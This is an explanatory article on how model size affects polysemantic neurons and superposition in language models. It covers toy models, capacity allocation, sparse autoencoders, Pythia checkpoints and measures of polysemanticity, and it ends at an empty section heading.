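# How model size affects polysemantic neurons and the timing of feature formation during training

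## Neurons, features and the two questions about model size

A polysemantic neuron is a unit in an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server). Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and polysemantic neurons prevent them from doing this simply by labelling every neuron and tracing the connections. Networks have grown by orders of magnitude since researchers first noticed this problem, and it isn't obvious whether growth makes it better or worse. It also isn't obvious how size affects training, during which a network starts out random and gradually acquires its internal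 structure. A bigger network might acquire the same structure sooner, later or in a different order.

### What a neuron is

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream, and each of its layers adds to that vector. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of a model's parameters, the numbers set by training, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

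If $h$ is the vector that arrives at the MLP, the layer computes

$$m = \phi(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}m + b_{\text{out}}$$

where the $W$s are matrices of learned weights, the $b$s are learned offsets, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of $m$, the definition that Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, also use. Each neuron has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which fixes what drives it, and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which fixes what it adds to the residual stream when it is active.

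The choice of axes in the residual stream is arbitrary, because rotating the vector and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. This doesn't work in the middle of the MLP, where $\phi$ treats each coordinate separately, so the axes there are not arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and typically reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a single neuron means, though it doesn't guarantee an answer.

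The usual way to find what a neuron responds to is to run a lot of text through the model and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active. Gurnee and colleagues did this for models of the Pythia family. In the model with 1 billion parameters, neuron 3108 of layer 6 fires on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. It appears to be monosemantic, meaning that it responds to one coherent thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) also reports clean cases, including neurons for single letters of the alphabet, covering 18 of the 26. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a more abstract one, a neuron for plural nouns across languages.

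Neuron 111 of layer 1 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, by contrast, fires on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can hide this variety. When Gurnee and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens for this neuron's strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that it detects a German word fragment.

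The opposite mistake, calling a polysemantic neuron monosemantic, is harder to rule out. A neuron that seems to respond to one thing may also respond to something so rare that no sample contains it, and the boundaries of that "one thing" are often unclear. The same researchers found a neuron for French text that also fires on French names in text in other languages. They reasonably count it as monosemantic, but say that proving it would be extremely difficult.

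### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

People often confuse features, polysemantic neurons and superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Polysemantic neurons are something researchers observe, and superposition, a hypothesis about how the network stores its features, is one possible explanation for them.

"Feature" is the hardest of the three terms to define. Elhage and colleagues consider several working definitions without committing to any, though they write with one in mind that ties features to the neurons of sufficiently large models. That definition is a little awkward for a question about model size, since it comes close to assuming that neurons become less polysemantic as networks grow. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), requires a feature to be a geometric structure in the network's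 activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept.

In practice most researchers model a feature as a direction. Feature $i$ has a vector $d_i$ with one entry per neuron, and when the feature is present with strength $a_i$, it contributes $a_i d_i$ to the activations:

$$m \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

If $d_i$ has a single nonzero entry, a single neuron represents the feature, but usually the feature is spread over many neurons. This linear description is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples, but most methods in this area rely on it.

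In superposition, the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles, so an active feature also registers weakly as other features. The network can still work despite this noise if most features are absent most of the time. Superposition among neurons makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable because, with far more features than neurons, the average neuron has to take part in representing several.

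The reverse doesn't follow. Take a layer with two neurons and only two features, say French text and cooking recipes, with strengths $a$ and $b$. Suppose the network has stored them so that

$$n_1 = 0.8a + 0.6b, \qquad n_2 = 0.6a + 0.8b$$

Both neurons fire on French and on recipes, so anyone inspecting their top examples would call them polysemantic. They respond to both features because the feature directions don't line up with the neurons, not because the layer has too few dimensions. There are as many dimensions as features, and a later layer can recover each feature exactly. For example, $(0.8n_1 - 0.6n_2)/0.28$ equals $a$.

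Training can also produce a mixed neuron for a different reason, which Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a single neuron that is either on or off. Text comes in four equally common types, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss (the prediction penalty that training reduces) of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron. The model can't tell A from B, so it isn't storing them as separate features in superposition, even though there are four types and only one neuron. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the features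 do not outnumber the neurons.

So a count of polysemantic neurons does not measure superposition, and if the count changes with model size, superposition may or may not be the reason.

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how finely concepts are divided. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the category is mammals and polysemantic if the category is species. The same problem affects counts of concepts per neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split each neuron's behaviour into distinct concepts, and found averages of 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, against 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But one of the Llama neurons has six separate explanations, including the "#" that opens a comment in Python, the "+" that marks an added line in a record of code changes,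 and unfinished snippets of code. These could also be counted as one broad concept, miscellaneous pieces of programming text. The averages are also not evidence about the effect of model size, because the three models come from different families and the study covered only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each chosen layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, researchers need some way to find the directions. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first, after the first has finished learning. It has to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder decides how strongly each dictionary entry is present, and the decoder adds the entries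 back up:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(m - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{m} = b_d + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of entry $i$ and $d_i$ its direction. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$, the offsets $b_d$ and $b_e$, and all the directions to make the following quantity small:

$$\lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, penalizes using many entries at once. Researchers normally fix every $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without using fewer entries, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

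Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors. One dictionary entry responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which this entry is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds to Arabic this selectively. The entry's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity follows it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Inspecting the 512 neurons one by one would therefore not have revealed the Arabic feature.

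Two cautions apply when researchers use SAEs to compare models. First, the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of entries is not the number of features the model has. For the same 512 neurons, the team trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 entries. Second, as Barez and colleagues note, an SAE can find interpretable directions in a layer with no superposition, so finding them doesn't prove that the layer has superposition. A later variant, the crosscoder, shares one dictionary across several saved versions of a model, which lets researchers follow a feature through training.

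### Steps, tokens and checkpoints

At each training step, the model predicts the next tokens in a batch of text, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss on that batch. Progress can be measured in steps or in tokens processed, which are interchangeable if the batch size stays fixed. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point during training. Most developers release only the final model, which can't be used to study when features formed.

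The main test bed for questions about size and timing is Pythia, a family of models built for the purpose. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They used the same data in the same order for every size. They also trained a second set of eight on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or about 300 billion tokens in all.

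An MLP layer in Pythia has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which gives these totals:

| Model | Layers | Residual stream width | MLP neurons in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 12,288 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 36,864 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 98,304 |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 196,608 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 327,680 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 524,288 |
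| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 737,280 |

Width and number of layers do not always increase together from one row to the next. From 410M to 1B, the width doubles while the number of layers falls by a third. From 1B to 1.4B, the width stays at 2,048 while the number of layers rises from 16 back to 24.

Biderman and colleagues published 154 checkpoints for each model: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 onward. The early checkpoints are closer together because a lot happens early in training. But there are none between steps 512 and 1,000, a stretch of about a billion tokens, so the checkpoints can't show when in that gap something formed.

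With only one training run per size, a difference between two models could come from their size or from chance, since a model's random starting point and the order of its data also affect what it learns. *PolyPythias* (2025) helps separate these causes by adding 45 training runs, for a total of ten at each of five sizes.

### The two questions

Researchers do much of their most detailed work on small models because analyzing a network closely is slow and expensive. They hope their findings also hold in the large models people use. If neurons become more polysemantic as models grow, or features form at different points in training, a method that works in tests on a small model could fail unnoticed on a large one.

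One question is whether neurons become more or less polysemantic as models grow. Either is plausible, because a larger model has more neurons to dedicate to individual features but also learns features that a smaller one doesn't, and it has to represent those too. The answer can also depend on whether one measures the number of single-feature neurons or their share of the total. The 12B Pythia model has sixty times as many neurons as the 70M model, so the number of single-feature neurons could rise tenfold while their share fell to a sixth of its earlier value.

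The other question is whether model size changes when features form. If a small and a large model both end up with a feature for Arabic script, the large one might form it at an earlier step, a later step, or the same step but after a different set of other features. Pythia models of every size have trained on the same text by any given step, so differences in timing between them cannot come from differences in training data.

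## How a network divides limited neurons among many features

Adding neurons to a layer gives each feature more room only if the network doesn't fill that room with new features. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of its features. Most of the theory therefore comes from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial data. The researcher chooses the features in advance and can see from the trained weights whether and how the network represents each one.

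### The toy model of superposition

Most later work builds on the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its input is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. The network has to squeeze this list through a hidden layer of only $m$ dimensions and then restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in the hidden layer that stands for feature $i$. The network represents the feature if the column's length is close to 1 and does not represent it if the length is close to 0.

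The artificial data imitate what the team believed about real features. There are more features than dimensions, and any given feature is usually absent: $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Some features also matter more than others, so the loss multiplies the squared error on each feature by an importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

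How a network represents five features in two dimensions depends on how sparse the features are. If they are present most of the time, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and does not represent the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, the network represents four of them in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, with directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

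Representing a feature removes the error on that feature but adds error to any others whose directions overlap with its own, an effect called feature interference. Without the ReLU, the added error always outweighs the benefit of representing more than $m$ features, so the network never does so. The ReLU makes much of the interference harmless. When a single feature is active, any feature that points partly the opposite way gets a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. A slightly negative offset $b$ can also cancel small positive values. Most of the remaining errors come from inputs on which several features are active together, and these inputs become rare as features become sparse.

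The switch between outcomes can be sudden. In a version with two features and one dimension, the team varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, which ranged from a tenth of the first's to ten times it. Depending on these settings, the network dropped the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the whole dimension, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes.

### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

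Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room a feature gets. They define its capacity as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j = i$, so a feature at right angles to all the others has capacity 1. A feature the network drops has capacity 0. The capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions, so $C_i$ can be read as the fraction of a dimension that feature $i$ occupies.

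Take two features in one dimension, with $W_1 = 1$ and $W_2 = -1$. Each has capacity

$$C = \frac{1^2}{1^2 + (-1)^2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calculates the error this sharing causes. Suppose each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability $p$, independently of the other. The hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the network outputs $\text{ReLU}(h)$ for the first feature and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second. Both outputs are correct unless both features are on, in which case the features cancel and both outputs are zero. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. If the network instead keeps one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the error is $p$. For features that are on 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, while dropping one gives 0.01, fifty times as much.

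The pentagon works the same way with more terms. Five directions of length 1 lie 72 degrees apart in a plane, so each has two neighbors at 72 degrees (overlap 0.309) and two more distant ones at 144 degrees (overlap −0.809). Therefore

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(-0.809)^2} = \frac{1}{2.5} = \frac{2}{5}$$

The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, so the arrangement wastes nothing.

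With a third dimension and the same five features, an even split would give each feature a capacity of 3/5. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained tended instead to arrange three features as a triangle in a plane, with capacity 2/3 each, and the other two as an opposed pair in the remaining dimension, with capacity 1/2 each. Every feature then has more capacity than it had in the pentagon.

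But suppose the data contain two more features that the network had been dropping. The network can leave the pentagon unchanged and put them on the third axis, pointing in opposite directions. It now represents seven features, and the original five are as crowded as before. The team's networks, trained on 400 equally important features, behaved much like this. Doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features they learned, so the average number of features per dimension stayed the same.

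### Which features get a dimension of their own

What happens to the extra room depends on what it is worth to each feature. Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a budget of $D$ dimensions, which training spends so as to make the loss as small as possible. At the best allocation, every feature that shares a dimension satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the same for all of them. A little more capacity would lower the loss equally wherever it went, since otherwise the network could do better by moving capacity from one feature to another. Some features are so important that more capacity would still be worth more than $\lambda$ when they already have a full dimension. These get a dimension each. For the least important, even the first bit of capacity is worth less than $\lambda$, and the network drops them.

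Features can share a dimension only if capacity has diminishing returns, meaning that each increase in a feature's capacity helps it less than the previous one did. With increasing returns, every feature would get either a whole dimension or nothing. Researchers have found diminishing returns when features are sparse.

They then solved one case exactly. The network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. It has $D$ neurons, fewer than there are features, and each neuron squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $k$ is the average of $x_i^4$, which is large when features are sparse. For $k > 3$ the best allocation is

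$$C_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i/\lambda - 2}{k-3}$$

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The threshold $\lambda$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to $D$, so it falls as the network gets more neurons.

Suppose $k = 21$ and $\lambda = 1$. Features with importance above 1 each get their own dimension, those below 0.1 get no capacity, and those in between share dimensions. A feature with importance 0.55 has capacity 1/2. If adding neurons lowers $\lambda$ to 0.5, that feature gets its own dimension, and a feature with importance 0.08, which the smaller network ignored, gets capacity 1/15. The larger network therefore has more dedicated dimensions, but it also represents new features that share dimensions.

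Whether sharing becomes more or less common as a network grows depends on how many unimportant features there are. If importance falls in proportion to rank (the tenth feature matters a tenth as much as the first) and the number of features is unlimited, then in this example nine features share dimensions for every one that has its own, however large the network. If importance instead falls by a fixed percentage from each feature to the next, the number of sharing features stays constant while the number of dedicated ones grows, so a smaller fraction of features share. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine how polysemanticity changes with size. Dravid and colleagues have their own allocation model for neurons that recur across separately trained models.

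The formula also describes the best possible allocation, which training may not reach. For example, a small network may lack a feature because training on other tasks keeps undoing what it has learned.

A feature can have a dedicated dimension without having a monosemantic neuron. The output of this model is a sum of squares, and rotating the hidden layer doesn't change it, so a feature with capacity 1 can still be spread over several neurons, like the French and recipe features in the earlier two-neuron example. The hidden layer of the original toy model can also be rotated without changing the output, because the ReLU comes only at the output. Studying how many neurons are monosemantic therefore requires a model with a nonlinearity on the neurons themselves.

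### More neurons for a fixed set of features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) built such a model in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their data have 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so a typical input contains eight. A fixed random matrix compresses the 512 feature strengths into 64 numbers, and the network has to recover the original 512 from those using one layer of ReLU neurons. The researchers could change the number of neurons without changing the task, and they trained versions with as few as 16 neurons and others with 1,024.

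Because they knew the features, they could measure monosemanticity directly. They activated each of the 512 features alone, at full strength, and recorded every neuron's response. A neuron's score is its largest response divided by the sum of its responses to all the features. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its score was above 0.999. They say the exact threshold is arbitrary, but the scores had a clear spike at 1, so at least some neurons were clearly monosemantic.

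Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic neurons. Larger layers also had lower loss, but only until there were about as many neurons as features. Beyond that, additional neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The largest networks also seemed to keep gaining monosemantic neurons during training after their loss levelled off.

This late growth was clearer when the researchers made some features much rarer than others. They suspect the networks were still learning the rarest features, each of which barely affects the average loss. If so, a network can still be forming features when its loss curve is flat.

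The share of neurons that were monosemantic, unlike their number, peaked at one neuron per feature and then declined. The researchers think this may be partly because they didn't train the largest networks for long enough, but a decline is also expected when there are no new features for additional neurons to represent. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each and five had two, which makes 513 monosemantic neurons, about half the layer. A second neuron for the same feature lets the network estimate the feature's strength more accurately.

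In their most monosemantic networks with 1,024 neurons, the researchers also found a group of 65 polysemantic neurons that responded to a large share of the features. The group grew with the number of inputs to the layer, from 33 neurons with 32 inputs to 65 with 64 and 130 with 128. Together these neurons raise every output slightly in proportion to its input, which improves the estimates a little. They don't result from a shortage of neurons, so making the layer larger wouldn't remove the need for them.

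The number of monosemantic neurons also depends on training settings. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). Starting the neurons' offsets at about −1, so that no neuron is active at first, led to many more monosemantic neurons at nearly the same loss. In a harder task, recovering the absolute value of the difference between two sets of features, this starting point was not enough by itself. Two real models of different sizes could therefore differ in polysemanticity because of their training settings rather than their size.

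Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that polysemanticity is a network's response to having too few neurons. Their evidence fits this, but their experiments use 512 features at every network size. The loss stops improving at exactly the point where the networks have no more features to learn, and there is no reason to expect a language model to run out of things to learn about text.

### Polysemantic neurons that arise by chance

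Even when a network has more than enough neurons for its features, two features can end up on the same neuron by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*. Before training, a network's weights are random, so one neuron will happen to respond slightly more to a given feature than the others do. Training strengthens that response. If training also favors having few active neurons, that neuron tends to become the only one representing the feature. If the same neuron starts with the strongest response to both dogs and airplanes, it may end up representing both.

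A preliminary write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, estimates how often this happens. With $m$ neurons, the chance that two particular features start out on the same neuron is $1/m$. Among $n$ features there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{2m}$$

Only about half of the collisions last, which leaves about $n^2/4m$ polysemantic neurons. In the model studied, a neuron can take negative as well as positive values. If one feature pushes the neuron up and the other pushes it down, the network can distinguish them, and training leaves them on the same neuron. If both push it in the same direction, they interfere, and training removes one or both from the neuron.

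In trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the counts followed this estimate fairly well. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest, so adding neurons reduces the number slowly. Bringing the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons. In general, this requires roughly as many neurons as the square of the number of features, whereas having as many neurons as features is enough to remove the need for superposition.

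Dividing the estimate by $m$ gives the share of neurons that are polysemantic by chance, $(n/m)^2/4$, which depends only on the ratio of features to neurons. If a network with twice as many neurons also represents twice as many features, the share stays the same and the number of such neurons doubles.

The result depends on some unusual choices. The team created the winner-take-all effect by adding a penalty on hidden activations, which language model training doesn't normally include. Their training data also contain only one feature at a time, so two features that push a neuron in opposite directions never cancel each other out. One reader of the write-up predicted that this kind of polysemanticity would largely disappear if features regularly appeared together. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together in practice, but agreed that somebody should measure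 the effect. I expect both are partly right, because few sentences mention both dogs and airplanes, but features of grammar are active in nearly every sentence.

### Wider models and longer lists of features

Jermyn and colleagues held the number of features fixed in these experiments, but in real models it may grow with model size. If a larger language model adds features as fast as it adds neurons, its loss will fall but its neurons will not become less polysemantic.

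In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the loss falls with width in two extreme cases. They used a version of the toy model in which some features appear more often than others, and they controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights at each step. In weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, and the loss comes from the features it drops. How fast the loss falls with width therefore depends on how common those dropped features are. In strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from the overlaps between them.

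When there are many more feature directions than dimensions, the average squared overlap between two unit-length directions can't be much below $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, or number of dimensions. Errors from interference grow with the squared overlap, so the loss falls roughly as $1/m$, and doubling the width roughly halves it. In the toy model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies, but not when a few features were far more common than all the others.

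To test this on language models, the researchers treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the row of weights that the model uses to compute that token's score at the output. They examined four open families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with models from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. At this exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the size-dependent loss. From published results on Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred a similar exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

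The fit is good, but it doesn't prove that superposition is the cause. Wider models in these families also tend to have more layers, and the researchers have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also found that the average squared overlap between token directions is roughly $1/m$, as predicted, but random directions would have the same average. This shows that the directions are well spread out, which the theory requires but which isn't specific to it.

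If the theory is right, the loss can improve a great deal while every feature still shares dimensions with others. When $n$ features of equal length are spread as evenly as possible over $m$ dimensions, each has capacity $m/n$. Treating each token in a 50,000-token vocabulary as a feature, that is about 0.01 at the width of the smallest Pythia model (512) and about 0.1 at the width of the largest (5,120). Each token has ten times as much capacity in the larger model, but still far less than a full dimension. These are dimensions of the residual stream, so the calculation doesn't apply directly to MLP neurons.

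Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) showed in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* that widening the toy model is enough to move it from weak superposition, where it represents only some features, to strong superposition, where it represents all of them. In their main experiment, the data had 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of substantial length and one with vectors near zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature.

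The change comes from comparing two costs. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it causes interference, which decreases with width, so beyond some width it is worth representing everything. If $\bar{E}$ is the average number of active features, this critical width grows as

$$m^* \sim \bar{E}\,\log\frac{n}{\bar{E}}$$

up to a constant factor. For the main experiment the right-hand side is about 265, far below the 10,000 dimensions that would give each feature its own. Below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on $m$. Well above it, the loss falls as $1/m$, in agreement with Liu and colleagues.

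The most interesting result for polysemanticity is that the number of represented features per dimension was above 1 at every width tested and peaked around the critical width. Widening a narrow network made its dimensions more crowded, because the number of represented features grew faster than the number of dimensions. Further widening reduced the crowding only after the network represented every feature. This differs somewhat from the constant ratio that Elhage and colleagues found, but neither result supports the expectation that features always share dimensions less in wider networks.

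It isn't clear whether language models are above or below the critical width. The evidence from the four families suggests that they represent every token. But a language model of any size has to give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so training strongly favors representing them all. Nothing similar forces a small model to represent an obscure chess opening or a rarely used programming library. We can't apply the formula for the critical width to features like these, because nobody knows their $n$ or $\bar{E}$.

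Guo and colleagues also varied how often individual features appear. When some features were more frequent than others, the networks represented the most frequent first and the rarest last, and had to be wider to represent them all. The researchers assumed that features are directions, considered only moderate differences in frequency, and largely ignored features that tend to occur together. If the same order holds in language models, a wider model will mostly add rare features.

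## How polysemanticity is measured

Jermyn and colleagues knew the features in their toy models, so they could divide a neuron's largest response to any one feature by the sum of its responses to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. The earlier neuron that responds to French with strength 0.8 and to recipes with strength 0.6 scores $0.8/1.4 \approx 0.57$. The score can overstate polysemanticity. A neuron that responds to one feature with strength 1 and to 500 others with strength 0.002 scores only 0.5, though most people would call it close to monosemantic.

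Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers can't compute this score for one. They use substitute measures, which can give different results for the same neuron.

### Judging the strongest examples

The simplest proxy for polysemanticity is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, often 20 of them, and have a person or a model judge whether they share one theme. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge neurons in OpenCLIP, a family of vision models. For each neuron, they supplied the 20 images that activated it most, along with maps of where in each image the neuron was active, and asked whether the responses reflected a single coherent visual feature. The score for a group of neurons is the fraction judged monosemantic.

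The main weakness of judging a neuron by its strongest examples is that they may not be typical, as with the neuron whose top examples nearly all came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a unit's activation range. They studied coordinates of the hidden state that each layer produces, not MLP neurons. One coordinate in Llama-3.2-3B responded mainly to business news. Stories near its average activation were about earnings and share prices, but those near the top of its range also involved software and chip design. Someone who looked only at the strongest examples might have concluded that the coordinate represented technology.

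A more reliable check is to compute the neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for several neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport. Most responded to words about that sport in general, and the hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada. Averages can still hide a rare second feature, since a few strong activations barely change them.

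### Scoring explanations by prediction

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the judging in 2023. A language model reads the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "French text". A second model, the simulator, gets only the explanation and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations. One coherent feature is easier to describe than a mixture, so a high score suggests the neuron is monosemantic.

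This inference can be wrong for both high and low scores. An explanation that lists academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests could predict a polysemantic neuron's activations quite well. The score also depends on how good the two models are, so a monosemantic neuron can score badly if the explaining model doesn't recognize its concept or the simulator can't apply it.

An explanation of a neuron may also fit the inputs that activate it most strongly but few others. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, tested this on 150 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They derived descriptions from the neurons' weights and compared them with descriptions that another team had written from top examples and selected with a simulator. A language model judged which description better explained each activating input.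 For inputs ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, it chose the weight-based description in 63% to 69% of comparisons.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. The automatic label for one dictionary entry is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the entry is active on 47.5% of the paper's inputs. Testing the label's predictions on ordinary text, not just on the examples that activate the entry most strongly, would have exposed the mistake.

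### Sparse probing

The measures so far start from a neuron and look for its features. Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for its neurons. The researcher needs a set of texts with labels, for example French or not French, and trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from a layer's activations. A $k$-sparse probe may use at most $k$ neurons:

$$P(\text{French}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{j \in K} w_j m_j\Big), \qquad |K| \le k$$

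Here $m_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $K$ is the chosen set of neurons, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability.

Choosing the subset $K$ is hard because a layer with thousands of neurons has an enormous number of possible subsets. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained probes with $k$ falling from 256 to 1, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights. For small $k$, they also used a slower method that provably finds the best subset.

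They scored each probe on new data. Precision is the fraction of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the fraction of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A high F1 at $k = 1$ means one neuron is enough to detect the feature. If F1 is low at $k = 1$ and high at $k = 10$, the information is spread over several neurons.

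A feature spread across several neurons may be a combination of simpler features rather than a feature in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. If a layer has monosemantic neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", a probe for living female soccer players will do badly with one neuron and well with three, even though none of the three is polysemantic.

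A high F1 can also be misleading, because it depends on the negative examples. Suppose a neuron fires on all French tokens and on 1% of other tokens. On a test set with 1,000 French tokens and 1,000 others, it fires on 10 of the others, so its precision is 0.99 and its F1 is 0.995. In text where only one token in a thousand is French, it fires on about ten other tokens for every French one, so its precision drops to 0.09 and its F1 to 0.17. Gurnee and colleagues found a real case when probing for the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section titles.

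A cruder way to use labels is to check whether the same units are important for several classes. Haider and colleagues took the 30% of coordinates that were most active for each class in a dataset and counted those that appeared on more than one list. For positive and negative film reviews in GPT-2, the overlap was above 60%, compared with 30% for two random lists. Both classes consist of film reviews, and a coordinate that is highly active on all text would make both lists, so the overlap doesn't show that the coordinates mix unrelated concepts.

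### Distances between top examples

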